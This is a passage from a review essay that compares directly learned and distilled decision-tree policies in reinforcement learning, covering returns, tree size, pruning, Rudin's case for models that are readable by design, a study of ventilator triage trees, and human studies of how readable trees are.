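The method runs the expert, groups the visited states into clusters and labels slightly altered copies of the cluster centres, so that the starting area, which the expert visits constantly, doesn't dominate the data. To choose each test in the tree, it draws random boundaries through sampled states and scores each one by how well separate linear formulas on its two sides reproduce the expert's actions. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search refines the best boundary. Once the tree is grown, the method drops inputs that hardly matter and merges neighbouring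 leaves that can share a formula. A DAgger loop repeats the process.

ORCAID's policy for the continuous mountain car has two rules. One applies a force of 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position, and the other a force of 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is its velocity. Three tests, two of them oblique, decide which rule applies. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure a policy's size by counting the terms in its tests and formulas, which gives 16 for this one. Custode's one-test evolved tree, which also solved this task, has a size of 5 by the same count, so most of the terms in ORCAID's policy are there to reproduce the expert.

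Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's returns were similar to or higher than those of three alternatives that copied the same experts. The closest alternative, a rule learner called Cubist, always needed a larger model. Ordinary CART trees with constant leaves did much worse, sometimes earning less than 75% of the expert's reward. As in earlier studies, copying the expert's actions more accurately didn't always lead to a higher return.

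The size comparison with CART is less convincing. The paper defines an ordinary tree's size as the number of inputs times the number of leaves, plus the sum of the leaves' depths. By this definition, a depth-3 tree for HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and six motors, would have a size of 17 × 8 + 3 × 8 = 160. But the tree has only seven tests and 48 constants, six in each of its eight leaves, so part of ORCAID's lead comes from how the paper measures size.

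Six language models also judged how understandable the policies were. They rated ORCAID's policies above CART's in every verdict on seven tasks and in half of the verdicts on the other two. Nobody has checked these verdicts against human readers' judgments, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave to future work. Their largest task has 17 inputs, and they expect anything much larger to need some way of reducing the number of inputs first. None of the nine tasks uses images.

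### Asking a vision-language model for the features

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, which uses models that process both pictures and text to replace the person who chooses the objects. It has four stages:

1. A vision-language model receives example frames and a short description of the task, and names the features that matter. For Atari Skiing, it chose the positions of the next gate's two poles, the nearest tree and the skier, and the skier's sideways speed.
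2. Another model writes code that computes these features from a version of the frame that a segmentation program has divided into regions.
3. This code is far too slow for training, so a small neural network learns to reproduce its output from 7,000 images. On Skiing, the network is about 20,000 times faster.
4. PPO trains a tree on the features. Each test uses one feature and a hard threshold, with a straight-through gradient like SYMPOL's, and each leaf holds short linear formulas for the actions.

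This makes iTRACE a direct method. On a small grid world, a motorway simulator and Skiing, the trees performed close to a network trained on raw images and outperformed an ordinary network trained on the same features as the trees. That ordinary network should be able to represent nearly any policy the trees can, so its lower score is probably due to its training.

The study also had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the whole tree themselves, and concluded that they couldn't produce valid policies. Both models are now old, so this result may not hold for current ones.

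The code-writing stage was unreliable. The researchers generated 50 programs per task, removed those that crashed or always gave the same output, and kept the most common behaviour among the rest. On Skiing, 36 of the 50 programs agreed. On the motorway, 45 gave constant output and only two of the remaining five agreed. On the grid world, two of nine agreed. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to programs scaling relative distances differently. Even so, two matching programs are weak evidence that the features are correct.

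People also had to write the task descriptions, design different extraction networks for different tasks and adapt the code for speeds by hand. The study didn't test whether people could read the trees, and a leaf with a formula for every action is harder to follow than a leaf with one action.

### SILVER: short trees over nameless features

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, start from 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen. For each recorded state, they calculate Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to the expert's decision. They use these values to sort the states into one group per action, then look for a state on the border between each pair of groups. The expert labels each border state with the action it would choose, and CART fits a tree to the labels.

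Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs of actions, so the whole tree is built from 36 labelled states. Even so, Qian and Zhao report that the tree copied from a PPO expert slightly outperformed the expert. On Road Runner, a tree agreed with its DQN expert on only 54.7% of states but still earned more reward than the expert. A formula-based copy on Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its expert on 82.9% of states but performed badly.

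One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695, and then takes action 7. These checks are easy to follow, but they don't reveal whether the agent is fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the tree's action from given states. This tested whether people could do the comparisons, but not whether they understood the agent's reasons. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack meaning, and plan to use vision-language models to find better ones.

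### Have direct methods worked on images?

There is little evidence that trees still work when the input is an image or has many features. iTRACE is the clearest success, but extraction reduces its three tasks to between six and eleven features, which makes them ordinary small control problems. Marton and colleagues report no Atari results for SYMPOL.

Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, went further by evolving the part that computes features from the image together with the part that chooses actions. On Atari games, they reported results comparable to neural networks when the game's timing was fixed, but performance dropped when the game repeated each action for a random number of frames. The random version is the better test because a policy can exploit fixed timing. INTERPRETER's Atari experiments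 also included random action repeats.

Exact solvers that need a list of states can't handle even object coordinates, because four objects that can be anywhere on a 160 × 210 screen have about 10¹⁸ combinations of positions. Policy gradients and evolution could use INTERPRETER's object features and differences unchanged, but nobody appears to have tried this on as many games as INTERPRETER's eight. Distillation therefore has the broader record on such inputs, mostly because direct learning has been tested less.

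### Where the opaque part goes

INTERPRETER's features come from code that reads exact values, so the policy contains no neural network once training ends. In iTRACE, a neural network extracts features from the screen for the tree to use. The extractor for Skiing has about 258,000 weights, calculated from its layer sizes. In SILVER, a network also determines the features, so the tree explains only the last step of the decision.

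Any mistake the extractor makes becomes part of the tree's input. In iTRACE's grid world, the extractor's accuracy on its four yes-or-no features is 100%, 97.9%, 97.5% and 97.2%, so between 3% and 7% of frames contain at least one wrong answer, depending on how often the mistakes coincide. These rates measure agreement with the generated code, which may itself be wrong. A proof about the tree can guarantee that the paddle moves right whenever the extractor reports that the ball is to the right of the paddle, but it can't guarantee that the report is correct.

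Still, a network that outputs the skier's position is easier to check than one that chooses the skier's actions. A person can look at a frame and see whether that position is right without knowing the best policy. Nobody can check SILVER's feature 12 this way, because no one knows what its value should be.

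## Which route gives smaller or better trees when the studies are set side by side?

Researchers have run both routes on the same small tasks with a few named inputs. Topin and colleagues (CUSTARD), Vos and Verwer (OMDT and DTPO), and Marton and colleagues (SYMPOL) compared the axis-aligned trees from their own direct methods with distilled ones. In the table, a method wins a task if its average return is higher, however small the difference.

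| Direct method | Tasks | Expert behind the distilled tree | Size limit | Wins on return | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTARD (with MFEC) | 3 | Exact policy | Depth 2 on CartPole, none on the others | CUSTARD 1, VIPER 0, ties 2 | PrereqWorld: depth 3.9 against 6.0 for VIPER. PotholeWorld: 9.7 against 9.2 |
| OMDT (two hours) | 13 | Exact policy | Depth 3 | OMDT 8, VIPER 2, ties 3 | Same limit for both |
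| DTPO | 17 | DQN network | 16 leaves | DTPO 7, VIPER 10 | Same limit for both |
| SYMPOL | 10 | PPO network | Depth 7 for SYMPOL, 5 or 8 for the copies | Against depth 5: SYMPOL 7, copies 2, tie 1. Against depth 8: SYMPOL 5, copies 4, tie 1 | Control tasks: 51 nodes against 60 (depth 5) and 292 (depth 8) |

Direct learning wins 21 tasks, distillation wins 16, and 6 are ties if we use the depth-8 trees SYMPOL is compared with. With the depth-5 trees, direct learning wins 23 and distillation wins 14. These totals mean little, as the 13 tasks counted twice show.

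### The same 13 tasks with two outcomes

Vos and Verwer tested DTPO on the same 13 tasks as OMDT, except that they used a milder version of 3D navigation. OMDT beat VIPER on eight tasks and lost on two, while DTPO beat VIPER on five and lost on eight. On all three frozen lakes, OMDT beat VIPER and DTPO lost to it, though by only 0.01 on the smallest. So the choice between two direct methods can matter as much as the choice between direct learning and distillation.

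Access to a model probably explains much of this. OMDT receives every transition probability, whereas DTPO learns about the goal of the 12×12 lake only if its agent reaches it. With a complete model and at most a few hundred states, direct search looks like the better choice. OMDT's only clear loss was on tic-tac-toe, the largest task. The newer solver dtPaynt finds good trees for larger models, but it was compared with OMDT and exact copies, so there is no direct evidence of how it compares with VIPER at the same tree size.

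When only a simulator is available, I think the two routes are roughly even. DTPO and VIPER each won clearly on some tasks, and SYMPOL's lead depends on which copied trees it is compared with. None of the four studies includes a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, so they provide no evidence about tasks of that size.

The size limit also matters, but a tighter limit doesn't always increase direct learning's advantage. On the 12×12 lake, OMDT's lead over VIPER grew from 0.02 at depth 1 to 0.62 at depth 4. A depth-1 tree has only one test, so it can do little on that lake however we choose it. The lead is largest when a tree is big enough to play well but too small to copy the expert.

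The lead should shrink again with a looser limit on tree size, as it does on the two-switch pattern. VIPER's normalised return there was 0.34 at depth 3, but with 16 leaves it earned 997 points against DTPO's 1,000. Vos and Verwer also report that the two methods perform roughly equally with 128 leaves.

### Why the rows can't be pooled

The distilled trees copied experts of very different quality. Those compared with OMDT copied exact optimal policies, while those compared with DTPO copied DQN networks, some of which had learned little. On CartPole, the DQN network scored only 306 out of 500, and the tree copied from it scored 367. Marton and colleagues cite that 367 as evidence that their own VIPER scores, 457 and 480, are in line with other work. But their network scored 500, so their trees did worse than the network they copied, while the tree that scored 367 did better than its network.

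An exact expert isn't necessarily easier to copy. On the 12×12 lake, VIPER's copy of the exact policy earned about a fifth of the expert's return, even at depth 4. When VIPER copied a DQN expert with a cap of 16 leaves, the tree reached 0.62 and the network 0.64. A depth-4 tree also has at most 16 leaves, but a leaf cap allows trees that go much deeper on some branches. This may explain part of the difference, and the DQN policy may also have been simpler. The studies don't separate these explanations.

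The SYMPOL and DTPO studies both test on a pendulum, but their versions of the task differ, and a different route won in each. In the SYMPOL study, direct learning with SYMPOL scored −323 and the best distilled tree scored −854. In the DTPO study, copying with VIPER scored −207 and direct learning with DTPO scored −628. The DTPO version has two actions, full torque left or right, so a copied tree only needs to find where the expert switches between them. The SYMPOL version has continuous torque, so a tree with constant leaves needs many leaves to imitate the expert. I expect this difference in the actions matters more here than the difference between the routes.

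Tuning and data budgets also vary. Marton and colleagues gave SYMPOL and the neural network 60 tuning trials each, but fixed the distillation step at 25 recorded episodes, or about 12,500 state-action pairs. Their depth-8 copy of a network that scored 241 on the lunar lander scored −150. Ringer and Tokic copied a weaker network into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, which scored 233. The gap between the two copies is 383 points, about four times SYMPOL's lead over the depth-8 copy. Much of that gap may come from tree size, but it shows how much a distilled tree's score depends on how the distillation is set up.

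Depth, leaf count and node count are different measures of tree size, and simplifying a tree can change them. In the DTPO study, Vos and Verwer merged neighbouring leaves with the same action in every tree, including VIPER's. Marton and colleagues describe removing redundant tests from SYMPOL's trees but don't mention merging leaves in the distilled trees. CART often makes splits with the same action on both sides, so the distilled trees may have been larger than needed to choose the same actions. SYMPOL's trees were smaller on average, but on Acrobot they had 79 nodes, compared with 57 for the depth-5 distilled trees.

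The CUSTARD study used 50 trials, but the other studies used few runs. Both studies by Vos and Verwer used three. If two equally good methods are run three times each, all three runs of one will beat all three of the other in one experiment out of ten by chance. Marton and colleagues base each average on 25 scores, but these come from five training runs with five test episodes each, so they aren't 25 independent trials.

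Finally, the inventors of the direct method ran all four studies and designed some of the tasks. Tasks such as PotholeWorld and the two-switch pattern are good for showing that a failure exists but poor for estimating how common it is. I don't think the inventors hid unfavourable results (Vos and Verwer report ten losses for DTPO), but outsiders sometimes get different ones. Kohler and colleagues, for example, couldn't get near CUSTARD's original scores on CartPole.

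### Measuring readability without readers

We also can't use node counts to judge whether a tree is easier to read than another kind of policy. Kohler and colleagues (2025) criticise several papers on tree policies, including those on VIPER, CUSTARD and SYMPOL, for relying on node counts, because a person working out one decision visits only some of the nodes. Their alternatives are decision time and program size.

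Both measures depend on first "unfolding" every policy into step-by-step code. For example, a linear policy for the mountain car is normally a call to a stored model, but the unfolded version computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, then compares them to find the largest. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same score even when they had very different numbers of parameters, probably because the time and space used by the software library hid the differences between them.

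Kohler and colleagues then distilled networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of small policy: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small neural network. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object coordinates as inputs. Classic control accounted for 35,000 of the roughly 40,000 policies. For each task, they ran the best policy of each class for 100 new episodes, which removes some of the effect of luck in choosing the best.

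Trees are more readable than neural networks when readability is measured by the time for one decision, but a network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when it is measured by program size. This matches Lipton's distinction between following one decision and reading the whole model.

Kohler and colleagues found that no class of policy had the best trade-off between return and readability on every task. A small neural network had the best trade-off on the lunar lander and a tree had the best on Pong, whichever readability measure they used. On Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no small policy reached the score they set for solving the game. They also trained a model to predict readability from features of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the importance when predicting decision time and 36% when predicting program size. The model learned from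 only 16 tasks, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact shares.

All these policies are copies, so the study can't show which route gives better trees. It does suggest that on some tasks, choosing a tree may hurt results more than the choice of route does. That conclusion depends on the measures, which Kohler and colleagues checked against the broad findings of earlier user studies without testing new readers. Decision time may make the small network on the lander look easier to follow than it is, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, while a person finds multiplying harder.

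On classic control tasks, the distilled trees almost always matched their experts. The remaining question for these tasks is whether the trees are larger than they need to be.

### How much of a distilled tree can go?

Ringer and Tokic's study, which was still under revision in 2026, tests this by letting distilled trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves and then cutting them back. Two of their three pruning methods look only at the tree and its training data, limiting the depth or stopping at leaves that are already nearly pure. The third, which they call DACP, uses the return:

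1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, and measure the return again.
3. If the return has dropped too far, split the batch in half and try each half separately, so that only the nodes that matter stay.
4. Repeat with new counts, retrying nodes that earlier rounds kept, until nothing more can go.

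Step 3 is necessary because a rarely visited node can be crucial, like a test that is used only when the lander is about to tip over. Step 2 compares the return with that of the previous tree, so many small losses can add up until the return reaches an absolute floor.

These are some of the trees along the way for the lunar lander with continuous actions, where the network scored about 262:

| Leaves | Average return | Reported spread |
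|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

Cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, a 97% reduction, lowered the return by 13%. The return didn't fall steadily, though. The 126-leaf tree did worse than the 32-leaf tree, and removing one more leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the return by 38 points. Some of this variation is probably measurement noise, in which case the 32-leaf tree's score is somewhat lucky, because it is higher than those of similarly sized trees.

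The six-leaf CartPole tree, which lost no return in pruning, is close in size to the smallest trees from direct methods, DTPO's with four leaves and Custode's evolved tree with three. Ringer and Tokic report a similar pattern for the other tasks, without exact figures, in which return declines slowly at first and then sharply with pruning, though on Acrobot it temporarily rose. DACP did better than the other two methods on most tasks.

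Distilled trees are often needlessly large, but on these two tasks much of the excess came from letting CART keep splitting, and it can be pruned afterwards. CUSTARD's trees were shallower than the distilled trees on PrereqWorld, and SYMPOL's had 51 nodes against 292, but neither comparison used distilled trees pruned by return. I expect pruning would shrink both advantages.

Pruning can't fix every copied tree, because it only removes branches. On the ten-position road, for example, no leaf of the copied tree holds lane 1, so pruning can't produce the tree that earns 9.1. DACP chooses which branches to keep based on the tree's return, so the pruned tree is no longer a pure copy. In effect, DACP adds a short direct search to the end of distillation.

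### A fair comparison

The existing studies differ in so many ways that another one of the same kind wouldn't settle much. A fair comparison would need at least these features:

- **One unit of size.** Every tree goes through the same clean-up, and the researchers count its tests. They report the return at several limits, such as 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, because the winner can change with the limit.
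- **Good experts.** For each task, the distillation methods copy the best of several networks, and the exact policy where one is available. Equally good actions should also be broken at random in some runs and consistently in others, to see how much the expert's habits cost.
- **Strong versions of both routes.** Distillation should include VIPER, the method of Li and colleagues, which scores every action instead of only separating right from wrong ones, and a copy pruned by return. Direct learning should include a policy-gradient method, an evolutionary search and, where there is a model, an exact solver.
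- **Equal budgets.** The count of simulator steps includes tuning and the expert's training. A second set of results treats the expert as free, since many users already have one.
- **Outside testers.** People who invented none of the methods choose the tasks and run the code, and they tune on different tasks from those they report.

On tasks with a complete model, the comparison could also include the optimal classification tree for VIPER's weighted data, to show how much performance is lost through greedy splitting and how much through imitation.

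Three runs are far too few. On the 8×8 lake, DTPO's average had a standard error of 0.23 over three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. Twenty runs would bring the standard error down to 0.09, and getting it to 0.05 would take about 64.

This is feasible for small tasks. A DTPO run usually takes at most two hours on one processor core, so 17 tasks with four size limits and 20 runs each would need about 2,700 core-hours, or a week on the 16-core machine that Vos and Verwer used. Training a DQN expert takes longer, but the same expert can be used for all four size limits.

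## Is a directly learned tree more trustworthy than a distilled one?

A tree's return and size aren't enough to decide whether a hospital or a carmaker should rely on it. Some researchers distrust distilled trees on principle, because a copy can misrepresent the original. The best-known source for this worry is about prediction rather than control. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, not opaque models with explanations.

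### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation is a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs.

An explanation of a black box has to be wrong on some inputs, because if it matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust either model.

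Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS does not.

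Explaining a black box also leaves people with two models to debug, the black box and its explanation. COMPAS, a model that predicts reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of the inputs, about 73% of the forms contain a mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge can't know that without reading the model.

Rudin finally argues that choosing a readable model often means no loss of accuracy. When the inputs have clear meanings, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved performance much more.

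This last step is weakest for control, because Rudin's examples are single predictions from tables of data, whereas a policy's mistakes can add up over an episode. For example, none of the small policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled solved the game Seaquest. Rudin has never come across a high-stakes application that needs a black box, but she accepts that one might exist. Lipton also points out that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network, so choosing a tree doesn't guarantee a readable model. Rudin largely agrees, and says that no single definition of interpretability fits every field.

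The 90% argument also needs a qualification, because someone who has both models can run them on any given input and see whether they agree. But people mostly want an explanation so that they can predict what the black box will do in cases nobody has tried, and the comparison can't help them there.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

Rudin's objection applies to a distilled tree only if the network still chooses the agent's actions and developers present the tree as an explanation of them. That explanation is wrong wherever the tree and the network differ. If developers replace the network with the tree, the path through the tree is exactly how the agent chooses.

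The robot on the twelve tiles shows the difference. Suppose a network takes the same actions as the two-test tree in the bottom two rows but sends the robot left everywhere in the top row. The robot never enters the top row on its way from the start to the dock, so the tree and the network agree on every state in a recording. If the robot is then put down at (1,2), someone using the tree to explain the network expects the robot to go right and dock in two moves, but it drives to the left wall and stays there. If the developers had installed the tree, the robot would have docked.

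The two uses also need different tests. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied a DQN network for the lunar lander into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action:

| Copy | Agreement with the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree is the better explanation, though it is still wrong about more than one state in five. The logistic regression is a much better replacement. Similarly, the Road Runner tree that earned more reward than an expert it often disagreed with is a good replacement but a poor explanation.

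The usual way of sorting the literature hides this distinction. Saulières separates policies that are readable from the start from surrogates that imitate an opaque agent, so VIPER's trees count as surrogates even when the developers discard the network and let the tree act. Grand-Clément and colleagues similarly treat two problems as one. They cite Rudin in criticizing a study that fitted trees to optimal policies, because nothing guarantees that the trees perform as well as the originals. That is a fair warning about the imitation gap, but it isn't Rudin's objection, because anyone who installs the tree can measure its return.

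Even with direct learning, the tree people read may not be the one that chooses the actions. The soft trees that Silva and colleagues train on reward are hard to read, so people read the rounded version. If the soft tree still chooses the actions, the rounded tree is an explanation in Rudin's sense, and it can be as badly wrong as the rounded versions of the robot's soft node were. A distilled tree can have the same problem after it has replaced the network. Qian and colleagues print their trees only to depth 3 to keep them legible, but they report returns for the full trees.

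A distilled tree that is deployed as the policy can still mislead readers, though less seriously. It may contain tests that exist only because the expert broke ties arbitrarily, as on PrereqWorld. A reader can follow such a test correctly but waste time looking for a reason behind it.

### What each route can prove

The strongest guarantee in this literature is a proof that no tree of the same size earns a higher return. OMDT and dtPaynt can provide one when they have the full model and enough time. The simulator-based search of Demirović and colleagues can do so within its grid and starting states. All three are direct methods, but most direct methods, including policy gradients, evolution and learning in IBMDPs, give no bound on how much better another tree might be.

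Such a proof can also be used to assess a distilled tree, because an upper bound on the return applies to every tree of that size. VIPER's depth-3 tree for blackjack has a normalised return of 1.00, the most any policy can achieve, so it is optimal up to rounding even though nobody searched for the best tree.

Distillation's guarantee compares the copy with the expert, but it doesn't cover trees grown by CART. In practice, the expert's return is more useful than the guarantee because it serves as a benchmark. If a copied lander tree scores far below its network, the user knows something went wrong, whereas someone who evolves a lander tree without training a network has no such warning.

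For safety, the most relevant guarantee comes from checking the finished tree. Each leaf covers a box of states and takes one action there, so a program can check the leaves one at a time. To prove that the robot never falls down the stairwell at (2,0), we only need to check the three moves that lead there: right from (1,0), left from (3,0) and down from (2,1). The two-test tree goes up, up and right on those tiles, so the robot can't fall from any starting position. The proof is the same whether the tree was learned directly or distilled. The newest version of dtControl also gets its bound on the loss by checking a tree it has already grown.

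Checking is harder when the states are continuous. The program needs the equations of motion to work out where each box of states can lead, and the number of cases can grow with every step it looks ahead. Smaller trees help because they have fewer boxes. Bastani and colleagues found trees faster to verify than networks, but Kohler and colleagues object that the two kinds of policy need very different verification software, which makes the speeds hard to compare.

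A proof that a tree earns the best return doesn't replace this check. As we saw with the robot, an exact solver can certify a tree that behaves absurdly in states the tree never reaches. The reward and the simulator may also be wrong. Silva and colleagues trained drones to follow two simulated wildfires that always spread from the southeast to the northwest. Their best readable tree never sends a drone south or east. That works in the simulator, and the tree could be proven optimal there, but a drone using it couldn't follow a real fire that turned south. Anyone reading the tree can spot this problem, as easily in a distilled tree as in a directly learned one.

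### Who gets a ventilator?

The most serious application of a directly built tree policy so far is in the ventilator study by Grand-Clément and colleagues. When a hospital has more patients than ventilators, staff need a rule for deciding whom to treat that they can apply under stress and defend in public. New York State published one in 2015. It uses the SOFA score, which rises as more organs fail, to sort patients into low, medium and high priority when they first need a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours. Low-priority patients don't get a ventilator or have to give theirs up, and medium-priority patients lose theirs if a high-priority patient needs it.

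The study used records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators in three Bronx hospitals between March and May 2020, of whom 543 died. In the simplest version, a patient's state is the SOFA score and whether it is rising or falling. The penalty for a death is about 100 times that for a survival, and penalties rise by 10% with each further period on the ventilator to reflect the limited supply. The study's backward algorithm then fits one tree to each of the three decisions.

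The resulting policy is a simple rule that excludes patients with a SOFA score of at least 11 at the first decision or at least 10 at a later one. The state guidelines are harsher at the later decisions, where they can exclude a patient with a score above 7 who isn't improving.

The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the researchers simulated a shortage. They redrew patients from the same records 100 times and allowed only 180 ventilators, compared with the 253 the hospitals used at the peak.

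| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above the 543 on record |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree policy, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted optimal policy, SOFA only | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree policy cuts the extra deaths by 22% compared with the state guidelines and by 26% compared with first come, first served. The guidelines did particularly badly at the first decision. More than 40% of the patients they excluded there would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% if patients had been excluded at random.

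The unrestricted policy prevents 5.6 more deaths than the tree, so requiring a readable policy worsens the outcome here, contrary to Rudin's general expectation. Some of the difference may be due to the algorithm, which is a heuristic and may have missed a better tree.

A tree policy that used age as well as the SOFA score led to more deaths than one that used the score alone, mainly because it excluded about 234 patients on average instead of 192. Adding other illnesses and demographic data left the number of deaths about the same. Readability helps people catch errors, and they also need it to object to rules that could deepen inequality. A rule that counted diabetes against patients could do this, because diabetes is more common in communities that already have worse access to care.

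These results depend on some strong assumptions. Nobody in the records lost a ventilator early, so the data can't show how many such patients would die. The main results assume that exclusion is fatal for 99% of the patients who would otherwise have lived, while the doctors on the team thought 90% or 95% reasonable. The simulated patients also come from the same records used to build the trees, so the advantage could shrink in another hospital or with later treatments.

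The study also doesn't show whether direct learning was needed, because its main comparison leaves out trees fitted to the unrestricted policy, which Grand-Clément and colleagues describe as a naive approach. With a single threshold at each decision, a distilled policy might have been nearly the same as the directly learned one.

### Can people predict what a tree will do?

No published study appears to compare how well people understand directly learned and distilled trees. The existing experiments mostly test whether people can follow a tree more easily than something else.

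Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a directly learned CartPole tree, a rule list and a network with weights simplified to make the arithmetic easier. Participants used each one to work out the action in five states. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them more usable and interpretable. The study reports ratings and times but not how often people got the action right.

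*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) did measure correct predictions. In its online study, 231 people watched clips of a simulated car on a motorway. They predicted the car's next actions in four clips without help, then in four more with one of four explanations: a tree, a written description, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a program. People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four answers right than people with the simplified description, and 1.1 more than people with the original description.

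The tree led to better predictions overall, but participants with little computing experience did better with the simplified text, by about 2.2 points on a score that runs from −8 to 8 and takes their confidence into account. Participants as a whole still rated the simplified text as more useful. Those who had first watched the car finish its drive had a better attitude to it than those who had watched it crash, although the same policy drove both cars. People's ratings of a tree are therefore a poor guide to whether they understand it. The trees in this experiment were written by people and limited to depth 4, so the results may not carry over to trees grown by an algorithm.

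The human study by Qian and colleagues used a distilled tree, but it adds little evidence on trust. Fifty people answered four questions about a Ms. Pac-Man tree. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the root of the printed tree tests feature 13, so nobody could have answered them from that tree. Features 2, 4 and 12 are the ones on the published path of the Ms. Pac-Man tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier work, which suggests that the questions were written for an older version of the tree.

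Short rules may also not be enough. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people predicted an algorithm's behaviour with 85% accuracy when it met three conditions: availability, compactness and alignment. Accuracy was 54% for algorithms that didn't, and failing even one condition lowered accuracy. The experiment wasn't about tree policies, but it suggests a reason why a small tree can still be confusing. INTERPRETER's test that subtracts days from an amount of fertiliser is compact, but few people think about fertiliser that way.

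No study appears to have tested how large a tree policy can get before people can no longer predict its actions reliably. Rudin cites the finding from psychology that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests, but a person tracing one decision through it needs only three of them, so the finding doesn't necessarily make depth 3 the limit.

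There is even less evidence about correcting trees. INTERPRETER's developers fixed a Seaquest tree, but they had built it and knew what was wrong with it. No experiment appears to have given outsiders a faulty tree and asked them to find and repair the fault.
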